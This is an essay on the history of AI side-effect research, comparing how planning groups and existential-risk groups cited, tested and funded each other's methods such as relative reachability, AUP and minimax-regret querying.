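Both planning methods need a good model of the world before they start. Zhang and colleagues' robot needs a complete one. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) assumes that the robot's model omits the harm but is good enough to find the best way of doing the task. A SafeLife agent starts with a 25 × 25 window of coloured cells and no model of how they will change, which is too little for either planning method, as published, to work from.

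In return, the planning methods can adapt to a particular user. Suppose the user plans to throw the carpet away next week. A robot that asks about the carpet will cross it in 4 units of time, and one that learns from feedback will receive no penalty for crossing. Relative reachability at β = 10, or AUP at λ = 10 with the two goals above, would still send the robot past the box, wasting 2 units of time to protect a carpet the user doesn't want. Now suppose the box holds glasses that will break if the robot pushes it, and the robot's model includes the box's position but not its contents. Relative reachability scores the push as fully reversible and AUP scores it as nearly reversible, so the robot takes the box route under both methods at the same weights. A robot that asks about the box can learn from the user not to push it.

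The methods that don't consult a person still need someone to choose β or λ and to define "doing nothing". These differences don't rule out combining the methods. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using an impact penalty together with human oversight, so that the agent would need less feedback to learn what people want.

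## What the papers' reference lists show

If planning researchers and existential-risk researchers had ignored each other's work, their reference lists would show it. Nine papers, one of them in two versions, are enough for a first test. Four are the main papers in which existential-risk researchers developed an impact penalty between 2018 and 2020: Krakovna and colleagues on relative reachability and on future tasks, and Turner and colleagues, in two papers, on AUP in small grids and in SafeLife. The other five, from the planning groups, include the minimax-regret paper by Zhang and colleagues, the 2021 version of the overview by Saisubramanian and colleagues, and the symbolic-planning paper by Klassen and colleagues.

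The remaining two papers extend earlier planning research. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) considered a robot that has no safe way to do its task until somebody gives it permission to change something. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) extended the Toronto group's concern for other agents from symbolic planning to reinforcement learning. Although it uses reinforcement learning, the paper belongs to the planning strand because it appeared at AAMAS.

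This section counts only citations to side-effect papers from the other strand. It excludes citations to the paper by Amodei and colleagues, because both strands started from it. For the two Toronto papers, the count covers the works discussed in their main text.

Because these are prominent papers rather than a random sample, they can show whether particular authors cited particular work, but they can't give a citation rate for either field. The latest existential-risk paper is from 2020, so the lists also can't show whether later work, such as Turner's 2022 dissertation or recent alignment surveys, caught up with the planning research.

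### Who cites whom

| Paper | Strand | Cited from the other strand | Kind of citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues, June 2018 version | existential-risk | nothing | none |
| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | existential-risk | minimax-regret paper | short description and objection |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2019 version | existential-risk | minimax-regret paper | short description and objection |
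| Turner and colleagues, 2020 | existential-risk | minimax-regret paper | one of three works in a bracket |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | existential-risk | minimax-regret paper | short description and objection |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | planning | *AI Safety Gridworlds* | recommended as a survey |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | planning | *AI Safety Gridworlds*, first AUP paper | two of three works in a bracket |
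| Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2021 | planning | relative reachability, future tasks, both AUP papers | description and comparison |
| Klassen and colleagues, 2022 | planning | relative reachability, future tasks, first AUP paper | inspiration |
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, 2022 | planning | relative reachability, future tasks, AUP | building block and experimental comparison |

Each existential-risk paper from 2019 on cites the minimax-regret paper and no other planning paper on side effects. It is one of 27 references in the first AUP paper, one of 24 in the second and one of 26 in the future-tasks paper.

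The planning papers vary more in how often they cite existential-risk research. Zhang and colleagues cited one existential-risk paper among 22 references in 2018 and two among 18 in 2020. The 2018 paper, the first from Michigan, cites the other field no more than Turner's or Krakovna's papers do. Saisubramanian and colleagues cited four existential-risk papers among 50 references. Planners therefore cited existential-risk research freely only from about 2021.

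The relative reachability paper soon gained its one planning citation. The first version, by Krakovna and colleagues, appeared in June 2018 and listed 29 works, none from the planning strand. The minimax-regret paper came out at IJCAI the next month, but it was already in circulation by 30 May, when Garriga Alonso presented it in Cambridge. Krakovna and colleagues added the minimax-regret paper to their references when they revised their own paper in 2019.

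A work's absence from a reference list is weak evidence that the authors didn't know it. The SafeLife paper by Turner and colleagues doesn't cite Amodei and colleagues or Armstrong and Levinstein. Turner and colleagues had cited both works a year earlier, and they thanked Armstrong in the acknowledgements.

### What the existential-risk authors wrote about the Michigan paper

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues discussed the Michigan paper in part of one short paragraph. They accurately described its method, in which an agent that is allowed to change some features asks its supervisor about others. They grouped it with a method by Rohin Shah and colleagues that infers people's preferences from how they have already arranged their surroundings. They objected that both methods need state features, which makes more work for the designer.

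Shah was part of this circle. Krakovna and colleagues thanked him for comments on their draft, and so did Turner and colleagues in the SafeLife paper. Yet his method met the same objection to features as the planners' method. Turner and colleagues had also distinguished their approach from his in 2019, because his group assumed that the correct reward is a weighted sum of state features. The objection looks sincere, because Shah's method should have had a warmer reception if these researchers were judging methods by who proposed them.

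Turner and colleagues' objection to the Michigan paper is less convincing. They called the method a "whitelisted constraint scheme" and said that a designer may be unable to specify all the relevant constraints. The label is fair, because the Michigan robot changes only features it knows it may change. But Zhang and colleagues started from the same problem. They wrote that users lack the time, patience or foresight to mention everything that matters, and designed the robot's questions to fill the gaps. Their robot needs a complete list of features, but nobody has to mark in advance which ones the user cares about.

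The SafeLife paper cites the Michigan work as one of three references for a sentence about constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximizes its reward within set limits. Turner and colleagues then say that listing every constraint is difficult. The passage does not mention that the agent in the Michigan paper asks questions.

The existential-risk papers did cite planning research on other subjects. Krakovna and colleagues compared the side-effect problem to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The frame problem is how to specify everything an action leaves unchanged without an endless list. Turner and colleagues made the same comparison and cited a 1987 workshop on it. In both AUP papers, they cited a 2010 AAAI paper by Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier on computing policies when the reward is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues based their definition of regret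 on that paper.

Shared references of this kind give another measure of distance, which citation researchers call bibliographic coupling. Two papers are coupled if they cite the same earlier works, whether or not they cite each other:

| Pair of papers | Length of each list | Works in both lists |
|---|---|---|
| First AUP paper and relative reachability, June 2018 | 27 and 29 | 12 |
| First AUP paper and first Michigan paper | 27 and 22 | 6 |
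| First Michigan paper and relative reachability, June 2018 | 22 and 29 | 5 |
| First and second Michigan papers | 22 and 18 | 5 |

The two existential-risk papers share about twice as many references with each other as either shares with the first Michigan paper. The first Michigan paper shares six references with Turner's paper, including Amodei and colleagues, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a survey of safe reinforcement learning and the paper by Regan and Boutilier. It shares slightly fewer with its own sequel, partly because the sequel needed different mathematics. A low number of shared references therefore need not mean that two sets of authors are far apart.

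### What the planning authors cited

Amodei and colleagues' discussion inspired the Michigan group's setting, the room with the carpet, the boxes and the switch. Zhang and colleagues explained in two sentences that Amodei and colleagues would penalise every side effect, while the Michigan agent can talk to its user. They mentioned *AI Safety Gridworlds* only as one of three fuller surveys of the subject. In their 2020 paper, they cited Amodei and colleagues, the gridworlds and the first AUP paper together in a single bracket. They didn't cite relative reachability, which had been public for more than a year and a half.

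Saisubramanian and colleagues took the existential-risk research much more seriously. Their overview classifies ten methods, four of them from Krakovna's or Turner's group, by seven properties of the side effects that each can handle, such as whether the effects are severe, reversible or avoidable. Saisubramanian and colleagues wrote that relative reachability is hard to apply beyond small grids and depends on the choice of baseline, and that a penalty for departing from a baseline may discourage harmless changes along with harmful ones. They described AUP as a generalization of relative reachability. They objected that all four methods work only if the agent's description of the world is detailed enough to register the damage. Krakovna objected to the Michigan paper on similar grounds, that its method works only if the designer has represented the right things.

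They were less accurate about a paper from their own strand. According to the overview, the robot in the 2018 Michigan paper carries out a safe policy if it has one and asks the user only if it has none. But the 2018 robot already has a safe policy and asks in order to find a better one. The robot with no safe policy is in the 2020 paper. Since authors can misdescribe even the work of people close to them, Turner's incomplete account of the Michigan method is weak evidence of a barrier between the strands.

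Klassen and colleagues said Krakovna's and Turner's methods inspired their own at a high level. They considered these methods closer to their work than the two planning methods they cited, by Zhang's and Saisubramanian's groups, because those two rely on a person for further information. Whether a method needed human feedback therefore mattered more to the Toronto group than which strand of research it came from.

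None of the three Michigan and Massachusetts papers cites Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, although it had been public since May 2017. Klassen and colleagues don't discuss it either. The Michigan and Massachusetts papers also cite no forum posts, but both Toronto papers credit Turner with an informal discussion in 2019 of how an agent might protect other agents' ability to achieve their goals. This was probably one of his forum essays, and they cite it separately from his joint papers.

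The lack of forum citations in the planning papers proves little about the planners. Turner and colleagues cited no forum posts in either AUP paper, although Turner had worked out much of the method on a forum, and Krakovna and colleagues cited none in the future-tasks paper. Researchers in the existential-risk strand discussed their ideas on forums but did not cite the forums in their conference papers, so a planner who followed those papers' references would not have found the discussions.

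### Allowing for what already existed

Raw citation counts are unfair to the existential-risk authors, because most planning papers on side effects came out after theirs. It is fairer to compare the papers each group cited with the papers it could have cited.

At least four planning papers were available to cite by the autumn of 2020: the two from Michigan, the multi-objective paper by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, and the first version of their overview. Six existential-risk papers had appeared by the end of that year: Armstrong and Levinstein, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, relative reachability, the two AUP papers and the future-tasks paper. The table leaves out research agendas and forum posts.

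| Paper | Available from the other strand | Cited |
|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues, June 2018 version | 0 published | 0 |
| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | 1 | 1 |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2019 version | 1 | 1 |
| Turner and colleagues, 2020 | at least 4 | 1 |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | at least 4 | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | 2 | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 4 | 2 |
| Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2021 | 6 | 4 |
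| Klassen and colleagues, 2022 | at least 6 | 3 |
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, 2022 | at least 6 | at least 3 |

In early 2019, both groups cited only one planning paper because it was the only one available to cite. By comparison, the planners cited between about half and two thirds of the papers available to them.

Turner and colleagues first posted the SafeLife paper in June 2020, before the multi-objective paper and the overview were in print, but they thanked their reviewers in the final version, so they revised it later in the year. Krakovna and colleagues listed the SafeLife paper as a NeurIPS publication, so they were still updating their references that autumn. They cited two papers that Turner had published in 2020, but no planning paper from that year.

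Some of these omissions are easy to excuse. The overview had been public for only about two months by October, and the multi-objective paper was also recent. The second Michigan paper is the clearest omission, because it had appeared at AAAI in February.

Its readers would have learned how Zhang and colleagues wanted a robot to ask about side effects. Suppose a robot has to cross a rug to leave the hall, and can then continue over either a blue carpet or a red one. It doesn't know whether it may dirty any of them. It can start work once it has permission to dirty everything on one route, or give up once it knows that every route includes something it may not dirty. They wanted it to reach one of these outcomes with as few questions as possible.

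In their example, which has the same structure, there is a 50 per cent chance that the user would allow the rug and a 60 per cent chance for each carpet. If the robot asks about the rug first, half the time the answer is no and it can stop after one question. Otherwise it asks about the blue carpet and, if it has to, the red one. The average number of questions is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 3) = 1.7$$

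A robot that starts with the features most likely to be allowed asks about the carpets before the rug and needs 2.24 questions on average. Zhang and colleagues' two rules instead score each possible question by how much progress it is likely to make towards either outcome. On simulated 6 × 6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. They were also much faster than working out the best question exactly, which took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets.

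This improved on the minimax-regret rule, which doesn't use the probability of each answer. But the robot still needs a model of the world described by named features, so anyone who had set the 2018 paper aside for that reason could have set aside its sequel too. The multi-objective paper is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because its agent learns penalties from feedback without knowing beforehand which side effects matter. Krakovna and colleagues discussed learning from human oversight in 2020 and doubted that an agent could learn a general rule for avoiding side effects that way. They cited other researchers on learning from oversight, but not the planning paper that had just tried it.

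The result is fragile because there are so few papers. If each of the 2020 papers had cited one more planning paper, their share would have risen from a quarter to a half, the same as the second Michigan paper's. The order of publication explains most of the difference between the two strands, but not the small shortfall in 2020.

### Citing a method and using it

The citations between Krakovna's and Turner's groups were more than a courtesy, because each group tested the other's method. After Krakovna's group proposed relative reachability in June 2018, Turner and colleagues tested it alongside AUP and introduced the stepwise inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues adopted that baseline in their 2019 version, credited Turner's group, and tested the AUP measure in their own environments.

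In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues found a fault in the baseline they had adopted. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise method penalises the agent when it opens the door, because doing nothing from then on would lead to a broken vase. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has already been penalised and gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended comparing the results of the agent's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start.

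None of the four existential-risk papers, however, tests the Michigan paper's method in an experiment or builds on its algorithm. Their authors had some reason for this, since a method that asks a person questions is hard to compare with one that does not. If the simulated user always gives the right answer, the researchers have supplied the information that an impact penalty is supposed to replace.

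A comparison would still have been possible, and probably informative. Most of Turner's 2019 agents planned with perfect models, as the Michigan robot did. In his crate test, the direct route jams the crate in a corner. If the crate's position were a single feature, the Michigan robot would have no safe route until the user allowed it to move the crate. Once the user agreed, the robot would be free to put the crate anywhere, so it would take the direct route and jam the crate.

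A robot that could ask about the corner separately would avoid this. Zhang and colleagues mentioned permissions limited to certain values of a feature, but set them aside for most of the paper to keep the problem simple. Testing their method on Turner's crate problem would have shown how much the method depends on how the designer divides the world into features. That criticism is more specific than Krakovna and Turner's, and could have led to a better way of asking.

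Planning researchers went further and used the existential-risk methods. Saisubramanian's group tested an adapted version of Krakovna's penalty in 2022. The Toronto researchers used the future-tasks method more directly, but first had to change it in one important way.

In that method, Krakovna and colleagues imagine that the agent will receive a second, unknown task after the current one. In its basic form, an agent that finishes in state *s* receives the extra reward

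$$\beta \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Here *F*(*i*) is the probability of future task *i*, *N*ᵢ(*s*) is the number of steps the agent needs to complete it from *s*, γ is the discount factor and β is the weight on future tasks. An agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every later task that involves the vase. In a fuller version, the agent gets no extra reward for doing better on a future task than it would have after following the baseline, which removes its reason to interfere with other people.

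Klassen and colleagues pointed out that the future-tasks method doesn't protect what other agents are able to do. A tall robot can put an object on a high shelf and still use it later, but a shorter agent may be unable to reach it. With invented numbers, suppose the robot needs two steps to fetch the salt and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Fetching the salt is then worth about 0.98 to the robot, close to the maximum of 1, but nothing to someone who cannot reach the shelf. The future-tasks method counts only the value to the robot.

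Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replaced the robot's own future abilities with those of whoever uses the room next. In the simplest version of their method, the robot's extra reward for finishing in state *s′* is

$$\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

Each *V* is a possible value function, which gives the total reward an agent could expect to earn from *s′* onward. *P*(*V*) is its probability, and α₂ is a weight they call a caring coefficient. If every *V* describes the robot itself, the formula reduces, under some conditions, to Krakovna's. They presented their formula as a generalization of her future-tasks reward.

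They also borrowed Krakovna's idea of a reference state. The formula above rewards the robot for helping other people as well as for not hindering them. To penalise harm only, they replaced *V*(*s′*) with the smaller of *V*(*s′*) and *V*(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. Interference, the usual problem with a starting-state baseline, is less of a concern in the Toronto setting because nobody else acts until the robot has finished.

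Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues ran their experiments in a small simulated kitchen, where one agent prepares a meal and another uses the kitchen afterwards. They compared three versions of the first agent: one with no extra reward, one rewarded for protecting its own future abilities (as in Krakovna's method), and one rewarded for protecting the next agent's. In the salad task, where both agents have the same abilities, the version with no extra reward leaves the fridge open, which spoils the remaining ingredients and prevents the next agent from making its meal. The other two versions behave identically and avoid the damage. In the peanut and salt tasks, the agents have different abilities, and the version that protects the next agent's abilities sometimes avoids harm that the version based on Krakovna's method does not. In a cookie task, both versions with an extra reward make the next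 agent's work easier.

The version based on Krakovna's method leaves out her reference state, so the comparison gives little evidence about the complete future-tasks method. It does test whose abilities the robot should protect, and the existential-risk papers include no experiment of this kind on a planning method.

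## Conferences, funders and personal contacts

The planners tested and extended the existential-risk methods, but Krakovna's and Turner's groups never did the same with a planning method. One possible reason is that the two sides belonged to different professional communities. They published in different places, and most of the planners shared no funder with the existential-risk researchers. But members of both sides presented at the same workshops, and two of the main researchers worked for a time at the same university.

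### Where the papers appeared

The table below covers side-effect papers in journals and main conference programmes. It includes a short 2021 paper in which Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proposed changing the robot's surroundings, and a paper by Rohin Shah's group, which was close to the existential-risk strand. JAIR is the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and ICLR and NeurIPS are machine-learning conferences.

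| Venue | Planning strand | Existential-risk strand |
|---|---|---|
| IJCAI | Zhang and colleagues, 2018; Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2020 | none |
| AAAI | Zhang and colleagues, 2020; Klassen and colleagues, 2022 | none |
| AAMAS | Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2020; Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021; Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, 2022 | none |
| *AI Magazine* | Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2021 | none |
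| JAIR | Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2022 | none |
| NeurIPS | none | Krakovna and colleagues, 2020; Turner and colleagues, 2020 |
| ICLR | none | Shah and colleagues, 2019 |
| AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics, and Society | none | Turner and colleagues, 2020 |

No venue has papers from both strands, but existential-risk researchers knew the planners' conferences. The first AUP paper, by Turner and colleagues, cites two papers from the main programme of IJCAI 2017. One was *The Off-Switch Game*, about when a robot would let a person switch it off, by a group that included Turner's later co-author Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, who wrote the relative reachability paper with one other researcher, co-wrote the second, on faulty reward signals. These three had therefore published at IJCAI a year before the Michigan paper appeared there.

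Both sides also knew the ethics conference. AAAI is one of its two sponsors, and Saisubramanian and Zilberstein published a paper there on fair clustering rather than side effects the year after AUP appeared.

ICAPS is the main conference on automated planning, but it has no entry in the table. The Toronto group brought side effects to an ICAPS workshop in 2022 with *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, in which Klassen, McIlraith and Muise urged planning researchers to work on the problem. They suggested that the field had seldom needed to because someone who writes a planning model by hand usually writes the goal too, and leaves out details irrelevant to it. If a program learned the model from data, the person setting the goal may not know that the model includes, for example, a vase. They also pointed out that the standard planning competition assumes complete goals, and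 they wanted safety tests for symbolic planners like those that *AI Safety Gridworlds* provides for reinforcement learning.

Preprints separated the groups less than conferences did. Both groups posted papers on arXiv, a public server where researchers share work before or without peer review. Saisubramanian's overview was there in August 2020, more than a year before *AI Magazine* printed it, so existential-risk researchers could find it without reading the magazine.

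Forum posts came almost entirely from the existential-risk side, but some of their authors knew of planning research. In a 2022 Alignment Forum post, *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri described side effects as one of the threats that misaligned AI poses to humanity. They counted about ten approaches to the problem, including environment shaping, the Massachusetts group's name for changing the robot's surroundings. They limited their analysis to three methods, which did not include environment shaping.

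### Who reviews a paper and who sees it

A conference can affect a paper's references before publication. It sends each submission to a few reviewers, most of whom have published at similar conferences, and they can only point out missing references they know about. A planning researcher would probably have been more likely than a deep-learning specialist to notice that the SafeLife paper omitted the second Michigan paper. After acceptance, the conference programme also influences who hears the talk or stops at the poster.

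Reviewers are usually anonymous, so this effect is hard to check, but some reviewing roles are public. According to Rutgers University's profile *Prasad Tadepalli*, Turner's co-author helped select papers for AAAI and ICML, another machine-learning conference, and did editorial work for JAIR. He therefore worked for two of the venues where planners published their work on side effects, but the profile gives no dates, and he may never have handled a paper on the subject. Saisubramanian reviewed for the planning community, and Oregon State University's page *Principal Investigator* lists an award for her work on the ICAPS 2022 programme committee.

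Venue does not explain which planning papers the existential-risk authors cited. IJCAI published both the Michigan paper of 2018 and the multi-objective paper of 2020, but Krakovna and Turner cited only the first. The 2020 paper won a Distinguished Paper Award, but the pandemic delayed that year's conference until January 2021, so the talk had not yet been given when Krakovna and Turner finished their NeurIPS papers.

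Venue did not stop the planners from citing work published elsewhere, either. Saisubramanian's overview and both main Toronto papers cite side-effect papers from NeurIPS, although neither group had published a side-effect paper in the main NeurIPS programme. Venue could explain the imbalance only if NeurIPS authors read IJCAI and AAAI papers less than planners read NeurIPS papers. That is plausible, but a dozen papers are too few to establish it.

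### Workshops

The two strands overlapped much more at workshops than in main conference programmes. Many conferences host these smaller meetings on one subject, usually with lighter reviewing, and authors often present work there that they later publish elsewhere.

AAAI workshops accepted existential-risk papers before the planning strand's first side-effect paper appeared. *Corrigibility*, on building an AI that does not resist correction, appeared at one in 2015. Three of its four authors worked with MIRI, and the fourth was Stuart Armstrong. *Quantilizers*, Jessica Taylor's proposal for an agent that pursues its goal less single-mindedly, appeared at another in 2016.

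In December 2017, Singh, of the Michigan group, presented *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Singh, 2017) at a NeurIPS workshop called Aligned Artificial Intelligence. About six months later, Krakovna's group posted the first version of its relative reachability paper, which cites nothing from Michigan. The two groups could have met at the workshop, but its programme does not record who was in the audience.

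Krakovna and colleagues added the Michigan citation in 2019, in a revision that they also presented at a safety workshop at IJCAI. The Michigan paper had appeared at IJCAI the year before, which suggests that they found it through the conference, but Krakovna could also have found it through Turner. His group had cited the Michigan paper in February 2019 and thanked her for feedback on the AUP paper, and her revision adopted the AUP paper's stepwise baseline. A contact within the existential-risk strand may therefore have mattered more than the conference.

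Appearing at the same event did not always lead to a citation. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley presented SafeLife, the game that Turner used for his later experiments, at SafeAI, an AI safety workshop at AAAI 2020. The conference's main programme included the second Michigan paper. The ethics conference where AUP appeared met alongside AAAI in New York the same week. Turner and colleagues thanked Wainwright for feedback on their SafeLife paper but did not cite the second Michigan paper.

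The next SafeAI workshop, in 2021, may have had more effect. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, a paper on impact penalties by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, appeared there. Saisubramanian gave an invited talk at the same workshop that covered Krakovna's and Turner's methods as well as the Michigan group's and her own. Saisubramanian and colleagues cited Lindner's paper in their 2022 JAIR paper, as one would expect if workshops led to citations. But they cited the preprint, so she may have found the paper outside the workshop.

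The Toronto group presented at workshops in both fields. In 2021 it presented an early version of its symbolic-planning paper at an IJCAI workshop whose papers are on a University of Massachusetts website. That year it also presented *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, at a NeurIPS workshop on safe control. A fuller account of that research appeared at AAMAS in 2022.

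The clearest meeting of the two strands was the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022, which accepted at least three papers on side effects:

- Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2022), in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, extended the idea from physical damage to unintended changes in what people know or believe. For example, a robot that tidies away someone's keys may leave them with a false belief about where the keys are.
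- Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, described a game in which the agent learns its true objective only after it has started acting. They showed that the best strategy is to balance the reward it has been given against its ability to achieve a range of future tasks.
- Griffin and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, proposed a penalty that depends only on the agent's final impact on its environment.

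By then the main papers in both strands were already out, so this workshop cannot explain who cited whom in 2020.

### Who paid for the research

The funding acknowledgements show one direct link between the strands, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The other funders include the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers; the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk and related problems; the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a consortium that funds university research for the chip industry; and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

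| Work | Funders named |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | US Air Force Office of Scientific Research; Open Philanthropy, through the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2020 to 2022 | Semiconductor Research Corporation |
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, 2022 | Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada; Canada CIFAR AI Chairs; Microsoft Research; a Chilean state scholarship for one author |
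| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | Center for Human-Compatible AI; Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| Turner and colleagues, 2020 | Turner: Long-Term Future Fund, and pay from the Center for Human-Compatible AI; Ratzlaff: DARPA; Tadepalli: US National Science Foundation and DARPA |
| *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, 2021 | Swiss National Science Foundation, for one author |

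Krakovna and her co-authors are missing because they worked for DeepMind, so there is little point in comparing their grants with other people's.

The table gives only weak support to the idea that shared funding led to citations. The Michigan paper has a funder in common with Turner's work and is the only planning paper on side effects that he or Krakovna cited, while the Massachusetts papers, which neither of them cited, have no such funder. But the Michigan paper was also the only one available in early 2019, and neither Turner nor Krakovna cited its sequel by the same three authors. If the Berkeley money did bring the groups into contact, that contact did not lead either of them to cite the sequel.

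Researchers also did not need a shared funder to cite existential-risk work. The Massachusetts and Toronto groups named no existential-risk funder, yet they cited Krakovna and Turner more than the Michigan group did. Nor did a shared funder mean similar ideas. Microsoft Research helped pay for the Toronto work and employed Ece Kamar, who co-wrote the Massachusetts papers, but the Toronto researchers considered Krakovna's and Turner's methods closer to their own than the Massachusetts group's.

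Both strands received ordinary government funding. Turner's funding came from organizations concerned with existential risk, but both his co-authors on the SafeLife paper had DARPA grants. The Air Force office that supported the Michigan group belongs to the same government department as DARPA. Matching funders by department therefore gives a second link between the Michigan paper and Turner's, but this link isn't evidence that the researchers knew each other.

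The link through Berkeley needs the same caution. Turner's SafeLife paper lists separate funding for each author, but the Michigan paper does not specify what the Open Philanthropy money paid for, which could have been a student's salary or travel to meetings, for example. An acknowledgement shows that a funder supported the research, but not whether the funder influenced the choice of problem or introduced the researchers to anyone.

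### Oregon State University

Turner, Tadepalli and Saisubramanian all worked at Oregon State University, but this is weak evidence of a close connection between the strands because Turner and Saisubramanian seem to have overlapped there for only a few months. Tadepalli joined the university in 1989, according to its profile *Prasad Tadepalli*. Turner spent six years there, advised first by Alan Fern and then by Tadepalli, and his dissertation is dated May 2022. Saisubramanian completed her doctorate at Massachusetts in September 2021 and was due to start at Oregon State that December, according to the university's talk announcement, *Sandhya Saisubramanian, Assistant Professor*.

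She and Turner therefore overlapped at Oregon State for about half a year. By then, both AUP papers and her multi-objective paper had been out for more than a year. Neither Turner nor Tadepalli co-wrote her main side-effect papers, and she did not co-write theirs. In the acknowledgements to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner thanks many colleagues and friends, including Rohin Shah, but not Saisubramanian. She and Turner may still have talked, since acknowledgements leave people out, but any conversations at Oregon State came too late to affect the 2019 and 2020 papers.

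Her JAIR paper shows how affiliations can mislead. She submitted it in December 2021, the month she was due to start, and it lists her Oregon State address. According to a note at the end, she did the work as a student at Massachusetts. Anyone who grouped papers by their printed addresses would attribute hers and Turner's to the same university.

Turner and his co-authors thanked six people for feedback on the first AUP paper and ten on the SafeLife paper. Krakovna is on both lists, but nobody on either list belonged to the Michigan, Massachusetts or Toronto groups. A fair comparison with the planning papers is not possible, because the Michigan paper of 2018, Saisubramanian's JAIR paper and the Toronto paper at AAMAS thank no colleague by name.

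Turner had contact with planning researchers. Tadepalli supervised him, and Fern, who has also worked on planning, commented on the first AUP paper. But he seems to have lacked regular contact with the few planning researchers who were working on side effects. In his dissertation, Turner thanked Tadepalli for trusting him to pursue his own research directions "even before their sense was apparent", which suggests that he chose the subject himself.

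Such contact was not essential, however. Alizadeh Alamdari and the other Toronto researchers worked at a different university from Turner and named none of his funders, but they still cited *Reframing Impact*, the series of essays he posted on LessWrong in 2019.

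## Words, examples and assumptions in the papers

Planning and existential-risk researchers mostly used the same words, probably because both groups started from the work of Amodei and colleagues. A researcher in one group could therefore have found the other's papers with a search engine, even without having met anyone in it. The two groups differed more over what had gone wrong when a robot stained a carpet. One planning group blamed gaps in the robot's knowledge, while Krakovna's and Turner's groups blamed its reward.

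### What a keyword search finds

A simple test is to search the titles and abstracts of nine papers. Five come from the planning strand: two by Zhang and colleagues, the 2021 overview and the 2022 journal paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues, and the symbolic-planning paper by Klassen and colleagues. Of the other four, two are by Krakovna and colleagues and two are by Turner and colleagues.

| Words in title or abstract | Planning papers found, of 5 | Existential-risk papers found, of 4 |
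|---|---|---|
| "side effects", with or without a hyphen | 5 | 3 |
| "negative side effects" | 4 | 1 |
| "incomplete" | 3 | 0 |
| "impact" or "impacts" | 2 | 0 |
| "interference" | 0 | 1 |
| "misspecify" or "misspecified" | 0 | 1 |

A search for "side effects" finds eight of the nine papers. Adding "agent" to the search would remove most papers about medicines and still find the same eight. The exact phrase "negative side effects" finds far fewer of the nine, because Krakovna's group usually left out "negative".

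Researchers often call Krakovna's and Turner's methods impact measures, but none of the four existential-risk abstracts contains the word "impact". Only two planning abstracts contain it, and both use it in its everyday sense, as in "societal impacts".

A search of titles and abstracts for "side effects" misses the first paper on AUP, by Turner and colleagues. Its abstract is about misspecified rewards and irreversible changes, and the phrase "side effect" appears only in the main text. A title search would also miss Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, which the Michigan and Massachusetts planners never cited.

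Vocabulary did not decide who cited whom. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues cited the AUP paper, whose title doesn't mention side effects, but not the relative reachability paper, whose title does. Vocabulary explains a little better why Krakovna and Turner did not cite the second Michigan paper that year, since its title doesn't mention side effects. But both already knew the earlier paper by the same three authors, and they also left out the Massachusetts group's multi-objective paper, which has "Negative Side Effects" in its title.

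A newcomer could find both groups' work in the online handbook entry *Negative side effects*. The entry takes its title from the planners' phrase, uses the SafeLife game to explain the problem, and lists both Saisubramanian's overview and Armstrong and Levinstein's paper in its bibliography.

Older planning research was harder to find this way because it used other terms. Klassen and colleagues list several studies of how one agent's plan can obstruct another's. Some of this work is about "social laws", restrictions on which actions agents may take and when, which can stop agents from blocking each other's plans. In 2017 Freedman and Zilberstein defined "independent interaction", in which an agent reaches its own goal without preventing another from finishing its task. Zilberstein later co-wrote the Massachusetts papers on side effects.

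### The same words with different meanings

The main terms were:

| Term | Who used it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effect | Saisubramanian and colleagues | an effect that people do not want and that the agent's model leaves out |
| Incomplete model | Saisubramanian and colleagues | a description of the world that omits details irrelevant to the task |
| Objective underspecification | Klassen and colleagues | a goal or reward that omits things people care about |
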